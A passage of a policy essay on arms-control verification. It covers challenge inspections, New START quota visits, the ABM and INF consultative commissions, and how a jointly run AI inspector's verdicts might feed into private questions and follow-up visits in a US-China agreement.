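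The test-ban treaty also discourages false alarms. If the council rejects an inspection request as frivolous or abusive, it can make the state that made it pay for the preparations or suspend that state's right to request inspections.

No member of the Chemical Weapons Convention is known to have requested a challenge inspection since the treaty took effect in 1997, although its rule looks very favourable to inspections. During the war in Syria, members relied on fact-finding missions and later gave the OPCW the power to identify the users of chemical weapons. A government that demands a challenge inspection makes a public accusation, may have to reveal how it learned of the site, and will be embarrassed if the inspectors find nothing. These consequences probably deter requests more than the possibility of a vote to block the inspection.

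Under New START, each side could make up to 18 inspections a year without giving a reason. Because these inspections implied no accusation, they were much easier to use than inspections prompted by suspicion. The two countries carried out more than 300 before the visits stopped in 2020.

Voting rules don't transfer to a treaty between two rivals, because they would either let each state launch an inspection alone or give each a veto. The rivals could let a neutral body decide, but there are few precedents. *Who Watches?* (Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, 2026) examined 99 verification mechanisms in 31 agreements and found that the parties inspected each other in 58 of the 61 bilateral mechanisms. International institutions handled 9 of the 13 provisions for challenge inspections, which the paper takes as a sign that institutional credibility matters in adversarial cases. It may matter,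 but those provisions are concentrated in treaties with many members, which tend to have an institution anyway.

### Asking in private

Bilateral treaties have usually relied on consultative commissions, in which officials from both sides meet privately to discuss doubts about compliance. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, which limited missile defences, led to the first such commission, the Standing Consultative Commission. It could consider situations that one side found ambiguous, so a government could raise a question without alleging a violation.

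Complaints sometimes led a country to change its behaviour without having to admit to anything. In the 1970s American officials complained that the Soviet Union appeared to be testing an air-defence radar against ballistic missiles, and the activity soon stopped. Soviet officials complained that shelters over American missile silos hid the work inside from satellites, and the United States eventually changed its practice.

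The commission was much less successful with a large radar that American satellites found near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, in 1983. The treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on a country's borders, facing outwards. Both governments agreed that the radar existed, but Moscow maintained that it was for tracking objects in space. It admitted the violation only in 1989, after relations had improved.

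A similar commission failed to save the INF Treaty. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile. Russia denied it and complained that the Americans had not provided enough detail for it to answer. The United States did not make the missile's Russian designation public until late 2017, presumably to protect its intelligence sources, and it left the treaty in 2019. Whether or not the Russian complaint was sincere, the accusation was easy to deny because it came without evidence.

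The United States and China have no comparable commission for nuclear weapons. In September 2026 they agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to continue a dialogue about AI, but War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) notes that neither includes any means of verification or enforcement. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) doubts that the old treaty-based approach can be rebuilt among three nuclear "peers" with unresolved disputes. Countries might therefore need a place to raise questions privately before they can agree on a treaty, and an incident channel could be a modest start.

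### What an AI verdict should lead to

Daley wants the parties to an AI agreement to decide in advance what counts as a significant breach and what its consequences will be. His example is a limit on AI training, but the advice applies at least as well to an AI inspector, because a government that has already seen an embarrassing score will want scores interpreted in its favor.

Both states should be able to question an AI inspector's verdict, including a verdict of compliance. Under the test-ban treaty, a state can base a request for an inspection on data from the international monitoring network, its own lawful intelligence gathering, or both, so it can still request one when the network has found nothing. If an AI inspector's clearance were final, a state that had learned to fool the inspector would also escape every other kind of check.

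The verdict also needs to come with evidence that the accused state can examine. A jointly run inspector has an advantage over the American intelligence in the INF dispute, because both sides can have the sensor data, model version and threshold. The accused state could rerun the case and confirm that nobody had invented the score, though that would not prove the score was right. To give a useful answer, the state would also need to know the place, date and suspected activity.

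But a cheating state would learn what to hide from a full account of what raised the inspector's suspicion. The evidence could also expose secrets unrelated to the treaty. Daley proposes that monitoring systems separate evidence of compliance from everything else they pick up, and that the inspected side be able to check what the other side collected and kept. He concedes that nobody knows whether this can work against a determined state. For an AI inspector, the two governments could share the data about the disputed site and let only a joint technical panel see the details of the model's reasoning.

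The test-ban treaty leaves the final judgement about any event to its member states, although its monitoring centre automatically screens out many events that look natural. Daley leaves open whom rivals would trust to judge ambiguous evidence, and Panda and McKeon observe that the main obstacles to nuclear verification have been political. A better model would not remove either difficulty, so it would be unwise to treat an AI inspector's score as a finding of violation.

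A score could still start the two-stage process of a private question and a follow-up visit. To keep visits from looking like accusations, the two sides could set an annual quota of visits, as New START did, and choose half of the sites at random, so that outsiders would not know which visits had followed an alarm. A state that refused a visit would give its rival firmer grounds for complaint than any score, because both governments would know whether it had let the inspectors in.

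In 1992 the IAEA's analysis of plutonium samples did not match what North Korea had declared, suggesting that the country had separated more plutonium than it admitted. The agency asked for more information and then, in February 1993, for access to two sites that it suspected held nuclear waste. North Korea refused. That April the IAEA's Board of Governors found North Korea in non-compliance and reported it to the UN Security Council, although nobody had established how much plutonium it had made.
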